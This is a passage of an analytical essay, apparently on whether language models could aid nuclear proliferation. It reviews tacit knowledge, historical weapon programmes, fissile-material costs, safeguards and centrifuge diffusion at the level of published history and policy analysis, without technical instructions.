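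The visits also gave the Glasgow group a reason to persist. After a few days in Moscow they trusted the Russian results, though they had not yet seen a high figure, and they kept trusting them through months of failure. A person who fails after following a language model's advice has to decide whether the advice was wrong or he made a mistake in carrying it out. If he can't tell, he may abandon good advice or waste a year following bad advice.

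*A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial that retells the sapphire story, calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". That goes too far for the laser and sapphire cases, where the documents available at the time were plainly not enough. But those cases don't show whether better documents would have been enough. That is the question that matters for AI, because a model may give its user explanations that no existing article contains.

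### Slowing a programme and stopping it

Dennis argues that missing tacit knowledge slows a state's programme but does not stop it. This depends on people being able to develop the skill themselves. He writes that in the British and Soviet programmes, tacit knowledge "didn't so much move as it was invented anew". Newcomers also know that a nuclear weapon can be built, which the first builders did not. A physicist told Collins much the same about another laser, which took so much patience to start that nobody would have believed in it without knowing that it worked.

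Dennis's view is closer to MacKenzie and Spinardi's than it first appears. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down, and they count at least three states that built weapons without extensive personal contact with an earlier programme. They put more weight than Dennis on how much work has to be redone, and suggest that a long enough break could leave nuclear weapons partly "uninvented". But their evidence does not support the claim that a state without tacit knowledge must fail.

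The argument that language models are harmless because text cannot carry tacit knowledge depends on that claim being strictly true. If missing skill only delays a programme and causes failed attempts, anything that reduces those failures helps somewhat, even if it never supplies the whole skill. The opposite argument, that models are dangerous because they can stand in for skilled people, requires that words can supply the missing skill or at least speed up learning it, and that the lack of this skill is what is holding the programme back.

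Delay can be enough to stop a small group. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a secret project has a 20 per cent chance each year of being discovered or falling apart. A three-year project would have about a 51 per cent chance of surviving to completion, and an eight-year project about 17 per cent. If an assistant cut the eight years to six, the chance would rise to about 26 per cent. Most such projects would still fail, but the assistant would have made a real difference, and this would be consistent with Dennis's thesis.

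Specialists have disagreed about how much skill a small group would need to build a nuclear weapon if it had the fissile material. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that such a group could make a crude weapon with readily available knowledge and equipment. He later co-wrote a less alarming analysis, which MacKenzie and Spinardi prefer. According to that analysis, a terrorist group could still succeed, but only with people who knew several distinct fields thoroughly. It noted that some of the necessary procedures had already been published in a straightforward form, but that the work was most unlikely to go smoothly without someone who had done it before. Nobody is known to have tried, so MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out a route that needs less skill.

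## What happened when weapon programmes were given the plans

Several weapon programmes have had somebody else's design information to work from, and their histories give a rough idea of how much plans help. They are natural experiments, since no researcher decided who received what. Unlike the imaginary country in the Nth Country Experiment, these programmes had to deal with real factories and shortages. But their other circumstances also differed, so each delay has several possible causes.

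### Documents without people: the Soviet Union

The Soviet bomb programme had American documents but nobody who had worked on the American bomb. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Kelly, 2018), the historian David Holloway described the first leaks. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. German troops were advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the intelligence service, suspected a trap. About a year later, the physicist Igor Kurchatov read the report and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

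In June 1945, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence much more detailed material: a sketch, measurements and a full description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, already had his own design under way, but he and a few trusted colleagues decided that a copy would be safer. They tested the copy in August 1949, four years after Fuchs's documents arrived, which was slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken.

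Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his staff had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that when Khariton listed 70 people he wanted for the first weapon design centre, someone asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Engineering seems to have caused the most trouble. In 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy because the scientists knew too little about mass production.

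Khariton had a motive for playing down the spies' role. *The Khariton version*, which he wrote with Smirnov, was a response to claims that Soviet intelligence deserved the credit for the bomb. But Vyacheslav Trubnikov, then first deputy head of Russian foreign intelligence, took Khariton's side, though he might have been expected to claim more for his own service. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* reports that he denied that seeing a bomb was enough to reproduce it.

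Holloway believes that stolen secrets cut months or even years from the Soviet programme, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). MacKenzie and Spinardi think that Fuchs's data and the published Smyth Report gave the Soviet team enough confidence to try fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. Holloway also stresses that the Soviet Union had built up a strong community of physicists before the war. They could use the intelligence, and he thinks they could have built a bomb without it, though more slowly.

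We cannot infer from the four years how long it took to recreate the missing skill, because the Soviet Union was building a nuclear industry at the same time. In August 1945 it did not know where its uranium would come from. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, puts the American-led share of the world's known uranium at 97 per cent. Holloway cites official figures for 1951 of more than 600,000 people involved in the Soviet project, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it. By Gordin's account, the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians slowed the work more than the lack of weapon-building skill did.

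American forecasters knew about most of these obstacles but still expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. In late 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gave Congress estimates of up to twenty years. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date. According to Gordin, Groves judged the industrial difficulties correctly but did not allow for Stalin's power to direct the whole economy towards a bomb, regardless of the harm to the population. The scientists who guessed about five years came closer, partly because they gave the industrial difficulties less weight.

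### People without documents: Britain

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. They had to leave their written records behind, and the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration. When Britain began its own programme in 1947, it also set out to copy the American bomb. Members of the wartime team compiled a working manual from memory, which they hoped would spare them from repeating most of the work done at Los Alamos. Fuchs, whose spying nobody had yet discovered, was especially helpful. He remembered the American work unusually well because he had been reporting on it, and he had also taken papers with him.

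The team could describe the bomb clearly, but they had not taken part in every job at Los Alamos and often did not know how to make what they described. They also had to repeat experiments because the detailed results were still in America. In November 1944 planners expected Britain's whole postwar atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, five years after starting work on it.

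Lack of skill was only one reason for this. Other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff, and the country had less to spend than the United States on producing fissile material. The team also gave up on making an exact copy and spent some of the five years designing a different bomb. Its leader, William Penney, changed the design in 1950 because of a safety worry about carrying the weapon by air, and the team changed it again the following year.

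Britain's programme took a year longer than the Soviet Union's, even though it inherited more personal experience. The most likely explanation is Stalin's willingness to spend, and a comparison of two countries could not establish whether personal experience is the most valuable thing a programme can inherit.

France is a useful comparison because MacKenzie and Spinardi found no evidence that it tried to copy an earlier weapon. Some French scientists had taken part in the Manhattan Project, but they had worked on fissile material, not weapon design. The French programme ran from about 1955 to a successful test in February 1960, as long as the British one. China also seems to have developed its own design, and took about nine years by MacKenzie and Spinardi's count. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) puts it at only about five years, which shows how much these figures depend on when one starts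 counting. Plans and experience probably saved Britain and the Soviet Union some time, but too little to distinguish from the effects of differences in money, industry and politics.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede, against their own argument, that every foreign programme that carried out a test seemed to have succeeded the first time, as far as they could tell. If nobody could build a working bomb without skill learned in person, some of these programmes should have failed. North Korea's first test produced a much smaller explosion than expected, but that was in 2006, a decade after they wrote. The earlier successes suggest that a careful programme can recreate enough skill before it tests anything, though this takes several years and thousands of staff.

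### Livermore's first two tests

The best-known early failures happened in the United States. In September 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, which later ran the Nth Country Experiment. Dennis writes that Livermore's designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos. They also had American fissile material, funding and an existing test site, so this is the one case in which a newcomer lacked almost nothing except experience.

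Livermore's tests of 31 March and 11 April 1953 were both fizzles, releasing far less energy than intended. The first left more than half of the device's tower standing. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955.

Dennis presents this as an example of how hard it is to build a weapon without tacit knowledge, even for well-trained people with full access to secret documents. But Livermore was not trying to copy a Los Alamos weapon, and Dennis acknowledges that its designers wanted something completely different. In its own history, Livermore says both tests reflected its commitment to being a "new ideas" laboratory. More experienced designers might have failed with the same ideas, or might have foreseen the problems and never tried them. We can't tell which, because Los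 Alamos did not test those designs.

Even with a complete set of reports on weapons that worked, capable physicists could not predict how a new kind of weapon would behave. The case is much weaker evidence of how well they would have done if they had followed the reports.

### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan started its programme in about 1974. It got its knowledge of uranium enrichment from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked with the European enrichment company Urenco and knew about its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan therefore had Khan's expertise as well as plans. In 1982, according to press reports that Dennis treats with caution, China also gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs.

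American officials said that Pakistan needed several years to master the Chinese design, even though China had already tested it. One reportedly said that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis concludes that receiving the design had a minimal effect on how fast Pakistan developed its own bomb.

If China did supply the uranium, Pakistan had a proven design and the material for its first weapons at the same time. The delay that followed would then be the best available measure of what plans leave out. But this is one of the least well documented cases. The account of the uranium comes from Khan, as reported by the Washington Post in 2009, and the account of the delay comes from officials of a government that was trying to stop the programme. Outsiders also do not know how urgently Pakistan was working.

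Khan later sold nuclear technology abroad through a network of suppliers. Dennis writes that Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, including equipment for making the parts. It is unclear who in Libya could have used it. Muammar Gaddafi had already bought advanced weapons from the West that nobody in his armed forces could operate, and Dennis thinks that even with Khan's system, Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill needed to assemble a bomb. With so little expertise, Libya would also have struggled to notice any defective goods Khan sold it.

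The full system apparently never arrived, and Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, so its case is a weak test of whether plans and parts are enough. Libya lacked the staff to use what it had bought, which fits the view that purchases alone do not produce a weapon, but nobody knows what another ten years of training and practice would have achieved.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq relied heavily on methods that other countries had made public. To enrich uranium, it used a type of machine the United States had built during the Second World War. It also worked on centrifuges, and Carrigan notes that the specifications in a 1960 report helped. Dennis thinks foreign intelligence agencies misjudged the programme because they expected Iraq to start from the point other states had reached rather than repeat the Manhattan Project.

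Iraq was one of the most successful buyers of nuclear equipment, but its staff needed time to learn to use what they had bought. By the 1991 Gulf War it had not produced enough fissile material for one bomb and had not solved all the problems of designing one. The war and the inspections that followed ended the work. Dennis thinks Iraq might eventually have built a bomb, but that its enrichment method would have kept it from ever building many.

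Here too, the published information helped but was not enough. Weak industry, a shortage of technically trained people, the choice of a slow method and serious management problems all contributed to Iraq's delay.

### Bad management as a rival explanation

Those problems are central to *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), in which the political scientist Jacques Hymans set out to explain why weapon programmes have become slower and less successful. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a set of reviews followed by Hymans's reply, summarises his figures. Seven states began trying to build nuclear weapons between the 1940s and the 1960s, and all seven succeeded, in an average of seven years. Of the ten that had tried since 1970, only three had succeeded, taking an average of seventeen years.

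These figures count against the view that lack of information holds programmes back. The later states had far more to read, and several had foreign help, yet most did worse. Gordin adds that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. In *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, an interview with Keck (2012), Hymans called it striking that a 1940s technology was still so difficult for so many states.

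Hymans blames bad management. Scientists and engineers make progress on a bomb, he argues, when their government gives them ample resources, lets them control their own work and wins their commitment, most likely by appealing to national pride. Rulers of what he calls neo-patrimonial states, where power depends on personal ties to the leader, are more likely to interfere than rulers of states with strong rules and a professional civil service. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took charge in 1987, and Hymans thinks political control then stifled the programme. In China, General Nie Rongzhen protected his scientists from the interference common under Mao.

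Two of the reviewers accept that management matters but doubt that bad rulers explain as much as Hymans claims. Gaurav Kampani points out that Saddam left his scientists largely alone between 1981 and 1987, but they still achieved little. He puts more of the blame on the chief scientist, who chose his own variation over a proven enrichment technique and restricted contact among his staff. Kampani also asks why the same regime succeeded with chemical weapons and ballistic missiles. Matthew Fuhrmann observes that Stalin's Soviet Union was also neo-patrimonial, yet ran the second most efficient nuclear programme in history.

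Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies, which exceptional people or circumstances can overcome. That is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to test, because he can credit any success under a bad regime to an unusually good manager. He also admits that his numerical index of government capacity is very crude.

The comparison between the two periods has another weakness. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and governments have since built up export controls and inspections to slow weapon programmes. Some of the countries best able to build a bomb, such as Japan, have relied on American protection instead of trying to build one. The states that did try after 1970 may therefore have been weaker candidates, and they also faced more obstacles. Good management would have helped them, but it is hard to say how much.

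Missing skill and bad management overlap as explanations in a case like Iraq's. People recreate skill by comparing their failures and criticising each other's proposals, so a manager who stops them from talking also stops them from learning. But the two explanations lead to different expectations about outside help. If missing skill is the main obstacle, good advice should speed up almost any programme. Hymans expects foreign help to benefit well-managed programmes greatly and badly managed ones far less, and he thinks it may even harm some of the latter. If the same is true of help from a language model, states that already run their programmes well will gain the most from it.

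### When the people go and the documents stay

In these cases, a programme received information. The opposite test is to remove people and see whether their colleagues can carry on with the remaining documents.

The Soviet Union broke a promise to give China a prototype bomb, and in 1960 it withdrew the technical experts it had sent there. The two weapon designers among them left behind shredded documents that the Chinese could still read and use. China tested a bomb four years later. Losing the designers was a smaller loss than it might seem, because they had shared little in person; the Chinese remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". China also still had thousands of its own nuclear engineers whom the Soviet Union had helped to train.

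After India's nuclear test in 1974, Josip Broz Tito ordered Yugoslavia to build a bomb, but many of the country's best scientists had emigrated. Hymans blames their departure on the American Atoms for Peace programme, which shared civil nuclear technology and helped scientists find careers abroad. Fuhrmann doubts that Yugoslavia was typical. He thinks Iraq, Libya and several other states would have done better with more foreign training, and Carrigan's research partly supports him. She found that successful programmes almost always relied on their own citizens, many of whom had trained abroad and come home. Yugoslavia's problem may have been that its scientists did not return.

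Killing scientists is a more violent version of the same test. In June 2025 Israel killed a number of Iranian nuclear scientists in a bombing campaign that also hit Iran's nuclear plants. Whether such attacks can destroy knowledge is disputed, and the tacit knowledge literature supports both sides. Thirty years earlier, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that tacit knowledge is lost when the people who hold it die without successors. In 2013 Dennis described earlier reported attacks on Iranian scientists as a possible "ominous extension" of efforts to slow the programme. In line with his "show slower" argument, he expected that interrupting the growth of tacit knowledge would give diplomacy more time.

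The condition "without successors" matters a great deal because Iran had spent decades training people. Carrigan reports that by 2003 Russia alone had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. Those people could probably preserve most of the civil nuclear knowledge. Skills specific to weapons are easier to lose because fewer people have them. Dennis writes that even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 fully experienced weapon designers. Iran presumably had far fewer people with comparable skills.

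An earlier episode suggests how quickly Iranian engineers could recover some kinds of missing knowledge. They had the information and materials to build centrifuges, but a significant number of the machines destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually traced the fault to a small mistake in how technicians handled the parts. Carrigan estimates that they lost some centrifuges and probably weeks of work. But this was one small problem in a well-staffed programme. A team that had lost its most experienced members might face many such problems at once and take longer to recognise each one.

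The killings are also a poor test of how much skill matters, because Israel attacked the people and the plants together, and the United States bombed enrichment sites as well. If Iran's programme slows, outsiders will struggle to tell how much of the delay comes from lost skill, lost equipment or decisions by Iran's leaders.

### The cases compared

| Case | What the programme had | Result | What the case shows | What it does not show |
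|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A detailed description of the American bomb, but nobody who had worked on it | Test after four years | A strong state can build a copy without personal contact | How much of the delay came from missing skill and how much from the uranium shortage |
| Britain | Los Alamos veterans and a manual written from memory | Test after five years | Experienced people still had to redo much of the work | How long an exact copy would have taken |
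| Livermore | All of Los Alamos's explicit knowledge, and American material and money | First two tests failed; first success two and a half years after opening | Documents on old designs did not let newcomers predict how new ones would behave | Whether a copy would have failed |
| Pakistan | Khan's centrifuge knowledge and, reportedly, a Chinese design and uranium | Several years to master the design, by American accounts | A proven design probably does not bring quick success | How long the work took, since the evidence is thin |
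| Libya | Parts and the promise of a complete system from Khan | Gave up in 2003 | Buying equipment does not supply people who can use it | Whether Libya could have learned in time |
| Iraq | Published enrichment methods and much imported equipment | No bomb by 1991 | Public methods still take skill, industry and good management | Which of these Iraq lacked most, or whether it would have succeeded without the war |
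| China after 1960 | Its own trained engineers and some Soviet documents | Test four years after the experts left | A programme can survive the loss of foreign advisers | What losing its own leading scientists would have done |
| Yugoslavia | An order to build a bomb, after many scientists had emigrated | No bomb | A shortage of people can hold back a state that wants a bomb | Whether emigration was the main cause |
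| Iran after June 2025 | Many trained people, but fewer senior scientists and damaged plants | Unsettled | Attackers can remove experienced people | Whether the remaining staff can recreate what the dead knew |

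## Fissile material as a separate requirement

Most of the programmes that had someone else's plans still had to produce their own highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which took much of their time and money. Lacking material is a different kind of obstacle from lacking knowledge, because plans can be copied and shared, while each weapon needs its own material and a state has to keep running its plants to make more.

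Governments can also count fissile material, guard it and notice when some is missing, but they cannot take back a secret once it is out, as the US government found in 1979. A language model can repeat a document to millions of users, but it cannot supply them with uranium. Producing the material takes a great deal of knowledge, however, so the two requirements are not entirely separate.

### What material cost the Manhattan Project

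The United States spent far more on producing fissile material during World War II than on designing weapons. The figures below are from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which drew them from the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. They are in dollars of the time.

| Site or item | Main purpose | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
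| Hanford | Producing plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | Raw materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Designing the weapons | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | Other research | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | Administration | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | A reserve method for making plutonium | $27 million | 1% |
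| Total | | $1,890 million | 100% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together cost about $21 for every dollar spent at Los Alamos. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) argues from the same figures that the bomb was more a product of industry than of scientific research. He quotes Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, who told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

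The accounts list nearly three-quarters of the money as "plant", which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off costs. Most of the money therefore paid for a system that could keep producing weapons. Brookings divides the cost by the four devices the project had produced by August 1945 and gets $5 billion each in 1996 prices, but later bombs from the same plants would have cost much less.

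The United States also paid for several production methods at once, because it was in a hurry and did not know which would work. A later programme could read which ones had worked and choose one. Published history therefore makes material somewhat cheaper to produce, but a programme still has to build and run the plant.

Cost is an imperfect guide to difficulty, since a huge factory costs more than a few hundred physicists even where good physicists are harder to find. Wellerstein has a better argument from the German wartime programme. Its scientists were wrong about several things but were not very far behind. Germany still never came close to industrial production, and he thinks this mattered much more than whether Werner Heisenberg, its best-known physicist, fully understood chain reactions.

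Wellerstein also suggests why people think of the bomb as a scientific achievement. The government could publish the basic physics in the Smyth Report because physicists around the world already knew it, but withheld the chemistry, metallurgy and plant engineering. Popular histories have also focused on Los Alamos. A language model's training text therefore probably contains more about Los Alamos, which took 4 per cent of the project's money, than about the rest of the project.

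### Safeguards and physical protection

Safeguards are meant to catch a state that secretly diverts civil nuclear material to weapons. (AI companies use the same word for measures that stop their models from helping with harmful requests.) A state tells the International Atomic Energy Agency what material it has and where. The agency's inspectors visit, compare the state's records with what they find, and install seals and cameras. The inspectors cannot stop a diversion by force, but they may be able to report it early enough for other governments to respond.

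Physical protection guards fissile material against theft and sabotage, and each state is responsible for protecting its own material. The Frontier Model Forum describes two principles behind it. Sites have several independent layers of security, so an intruder who gets past one still faces the others, and the most dangerous material gets the strictest protection. Cameras help detect intruders, and barriers slow them down to give guards time to arrive. Operators also keep the details of their security secret, so protecting material depends partly on controlling information.

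Safeguards largely missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991. According to Allison and Herzog, its discovery exposed loopholes for undeclared sites and for equipment bought abroad. Inspectors who check declared material are unlikely to find an undeclared plant. Safeguards also don't cover most of the military material in nuclear-armed states, which those states guard themselves.

Even so, Allison and Herzog regard material production as easier to notice than the rest of a weapon programme. It gives off detectable emissions or requires large, visible plants, while people can work on the weapon itself in small laboratories. They describe three strategies for a state that may want a bomb. It can hedge by building up civil technology and putting off the decision, hide the programme until the weapons exist, or sprint, working fast and openly because it cares more about getting the weapon than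 about avoiding detection. The choice depends largely on how likely the state thinks detection is, so hiding would become more attractive if material were easy to produce unnoticed.

### Kemp's survey of centrifuge programmes

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could build a basic gas centrifuge, a technology from the 1960s, without foreign help or export-controlled items. Kemp is a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former science adviser to the State Department.

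Kemp argues that the technology needed for nuclear weapons has stood still while most countries' abilities have grown. The necessary tools were state of the art in the 1950s, but modern industry has moved well beyond them. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview about the paper, he says the technological barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. He had studied past programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, and examined what it takes to make the machine.

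The paper covers twenty countries, though Kemp told MIT News that he had studied 21 programmes. Accounts differ slightly on how many countries managed alone. In a sympathetic summary, Jenkins writes that thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help, and that several others could have. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives a figure of fourteen countries and quotes Kemp as saying that they used "only a minimum of technical and human resources". The two figures may measure different things, since a country could use few resources and still have had outside help. On either count, most of the countries succeeded alone or with few resources.

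Kemp also draws on once-secret American and British government studies. As early as 1960, a memorandum now in the Wilson Center's digital archive warned that the centrifuge could make enriched uranium, and so nuclear weapons, possible for as many as 20 to 30 foreign countries. A report by Union Carbide, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a plant for a weapon programme. The National Security Archive, which published the report, adds that such a country would need help from more experienced ones to do it quickly.

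The officials were estimating how many countries could make the material, so the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons today does not show that they were wrong. Kemp says that most countries able to make nuclear weapons have not done so, and MIT News gives Italy and Sweden as examples. Kemp attributes this restraint to their good relations with countries that oppose proliferation and to a widespread belief that responsible states do without nuclear weapons. If he is right, the small number of nuclear-armed states is weak evidence of how hard the material is to produce.

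Jenkins agrees that politics has done much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He counts nine states known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear activities after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and says that all but Iraq and Syria abandoned those activities, by choice or under persuasion, well short of a weapon. He must be leaving out North Korea, which joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and then built a bomb.

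Kemp wants governments to pay more attention to why states seek nuclear weapons, but he would keep export controls. He says the controls still make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges or produce fissile material in other ways. Jenkins adds that they force states to develop the technology themselves and spend time on the problems that come up.

The survey is weaker evidence about states outside it, because the countries it covers chose to develop centrifuges and many of them had strong industries. Extending the result to nearly all states requires assuming that the others have caught up with where those countries were decades ago, which is plausible for many of them. Making a working centrifuge is also a smaller task than building a plant and running it until it has produced enough uranium for a weapon.

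### Replies about skill, organisation and detection

Kemp himself says that one part, knowing how to run a research and development programme, is still hard. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own institutions. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, gives such obstacles much more weight. He distinguishes between getting access to a technology, using it, and fitting it into an existing programme. Blueprints and equipment usually arrive without the designers' tacit knowledge. Using them also requires materials, industries and engineers that the new owner may not have. Montgomery cites a count of at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, and judges that they had limited success.

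Montgomery's main example is the Khan network. Urenco had already abandoned the centrifuge design that Khan stole, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to use them. He cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed a simple machine on their own.

This comparison is good evidence that someone else's plans can be worse than none, but it does not count against Kemp. The countries that worked alone finished sooner, as he would expect if the technology is within most states' reach. For such states, information that helps engineers solve their own problems might be more dangerous than stolen blueprints, which might help little.

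Montgomery also argues that Khan's customers were easier to detect because they all used the same parts, which gave intelligence agencies something to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they had enough access to his network to track a shipment from the factory to the ship carrying it. Governments then tightened export controls, as they had after the discovery of Iraq's programme. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges ended up helping nonproliferation, because the programmes were slow and their purchases exposed them. He expects newer technologies, including AI, to have a small net effect for similar reasons.

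Tracking purchases is less useful for detecting programmes in the states that worry Kemp most, because they would make their own parts. He considers a secret centrifuge programme enormously difficult to detect. Montgomery accepts that such programmes are relatively stealthy but points out that outside analysts can now find facilities using satellite images and other public data, and have probably found one secret enrichment site in North Korea. Nobody knows how many plants analysts have missed, so nobody can judge how good detection is from the discoveries alone.

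Kemp and Montgomery both think that organisation matters and that many capable states never wanted a bomb enough to build one. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among the countries that explored building one and went no further. They disagree mostly about how many future programmes would fail through poor organisation. Kemp expects poor organisation to be a barrier for only a small subset, but Hymans's figures for programmes since 1970 suggest a bigger problem.

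Montgomery offers a way to reconcile the two. He cites research suggesting that non-military governments built around one leader's personal power pursue nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often. Most states might then be able to enrich uranium, as Kemp says, even though those that try are often among the least able to do it. This record would be less reassuring if a well-run state felt threatened enough to decide to seek nuclear weapons.

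### If a group stole the material

A group that stole enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium would not need a plant to produce it, but specialists disagree about how hard it would be to make a weapon from the material. In their 2006 article *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction: How Difficult?*, Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier concluded that a capable and well-organised group with the material could plausibly make and use a crude bomb. They rejected the idea that only a state could do it, though they did not think it would be easy.

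Michael Levi, in *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), also took the danger seriously but looked at the plot as a whole. A group would have to complete many stages and could fail at any one. He concluded that several imperfect defences could together greatly reduce the danger, even if none was reliable alone.

The political scientist John Mueller was far more sceptical. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he counted about twenty hurdles and concluded that the likelihood of success was vanishingly small. A group with an even chance at each of twenty independent hurdles has about a one-in-a-million chance of clearing them all. At 80 per cent for each hurdle, the chance rises to about 1 per cent, and at 90 per cent to about 12 per cent. The hurdles are probably not independent, since a skilled, disciplined group would do better at most of them.

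Bunn and Wier disagree with Mueller partly because they were answering different questions. Bunn and Wier considered a group that already has the material, while Mueller counted getting it among the hurdles. A reader could believe both that a group with the material would have a fair chance of building a weapon and that almost no group will ever get the material. They still disagree mainly about whether a group could recruit people with the right skills and keep them working together in secret. As far as the public record shows, no group has ever had enough material for a weapon, so there are no cases that could settle this.

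### Whom the lack of material holds back

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum judged that the main bottleneck is material, more than knowledge. It argued that it may therefore be better to focus on testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites than on the capabilities of AI models. Someone who hopes to steal material needs access above all, but for a government that plans to make its own, the bottleneck is partly knowledge.

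A lone novice has no realistic way to make fissile material and very little chance of stealing it. Learning everything a language model can explain about weapon design would therefore bring him little closer to having a weapon.

An organised non-state group would probably have to steal fissile material or find a state willing to supply it. Better design information would matter only if the group obtained the material. If Bunn and Wier are right about the remaining work, the group might then already have a fair chance of building a weapon, and good advice could improve it, whereas if Mueller is right, the advice would remove one or two hurdles out of many. Help with the theft would be a separate and possibly greater danger.

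A state whose civil nuclear industry already includes enrichment or reprocessing plants could make the material. The main constraints are its own decision not to and the risk that inspectors would notice, so an AI system would change little. Kemp's argument matters most for a state with power stations but no such plants. Its engineers would have many practical problems to solve, and Allison and Herzog think that language models may come to guide some decisions about producing material. If they are right, AI could help even though material is the bottleneck, because it would help with producing the material. Montgomery would expect the state's own organisation to limit how much it could use the advice.

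An established nuclear power already has fissile material and can reuse what is in its retired weapons. The main risk from its stocks is theft.

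## From a device that might work to a weapon that can be relied on

An actor with fissile material and a design could build a device that might explode. To have a credible weapon, one that both its owner and its adversaries expect to work, the actor also needs parts that match the design, evidence that the finished weapon will perform, and an aircraft or missile that can carry it. The weapon must not go off by accident, and its owner has to replace parts as they age.

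A change that helps with one of these conditions can hurt another. When Britain changed its bomb design in 1950 over a safety worry, the new design was further from the only version anyone had tested. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the US Department of Defense specifies how each warhead must perform and the conditions in which it must work or stay safe. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, has to design and make a warhead that meets those requirements.

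### How reliable a weapon has to be

A deterrent has to convince other governments for decades, but people disagree about whether this requires every weapon to be almost certain to work. *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (Buffett 2013), a student paper for the US Air War College, describes the view that an arsenal is purely a political tool, so the reliability of each weapon is not central. Buffett rejects this view, but simple arithmetic gives it some support. If ten missiles each have an even chance of working and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 99.9 per cent. Few governments would gamble on all ten failing.

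The calculation does not hold if all ten missiles contain the same faulty part, because they may all fail together. For a state with a large arsenal, a fault common to every copy is therefore a greater danger than an occasional dud. The state can look for such faults by testing and by taking old weapons apart.

A terrorist group could accept much less certainty than a government, but it would probably have only one device, so it could not make up for poor reliability by having more of them. Mackenzie and Spinardi write that South Africa's small, secret programme took some shortcuts to a crude device, though American intelligence could still follow it in reasonable detail.

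Estimates of how hard it is to build a nuclear weapon can differ because they are for different kinds of weapon. Official reports on American weapon work, for instance, describe a much higher standard than a less ambitious actor would have to meet.

### What a test reveals

North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. It had reportedly told China to expect an explosion equal to about 4,000 tons of TNT, but American intelligence put the actual figure at less than 1,000 tons.

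Whether the test was a failure depends on what North Korea wanted from it. The explosion showed that the country had fissile material and could set off a chain reaction, which was enough to alarm its neighbours. But its designers had predicted the result badly, and a military planner could not have relied on their next prediction without further evidence. Without the test, the designers might have gone on believing their prediction, and other governments might have believed it too.

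North Korea tested again in May 2009 and got a larger explosion. We can't infer how long the designers took to correct the fault from the gap between the first two tests, because North Korea spent part of that time negotiating over its programme. It had carried out six tests by the end of 2017.

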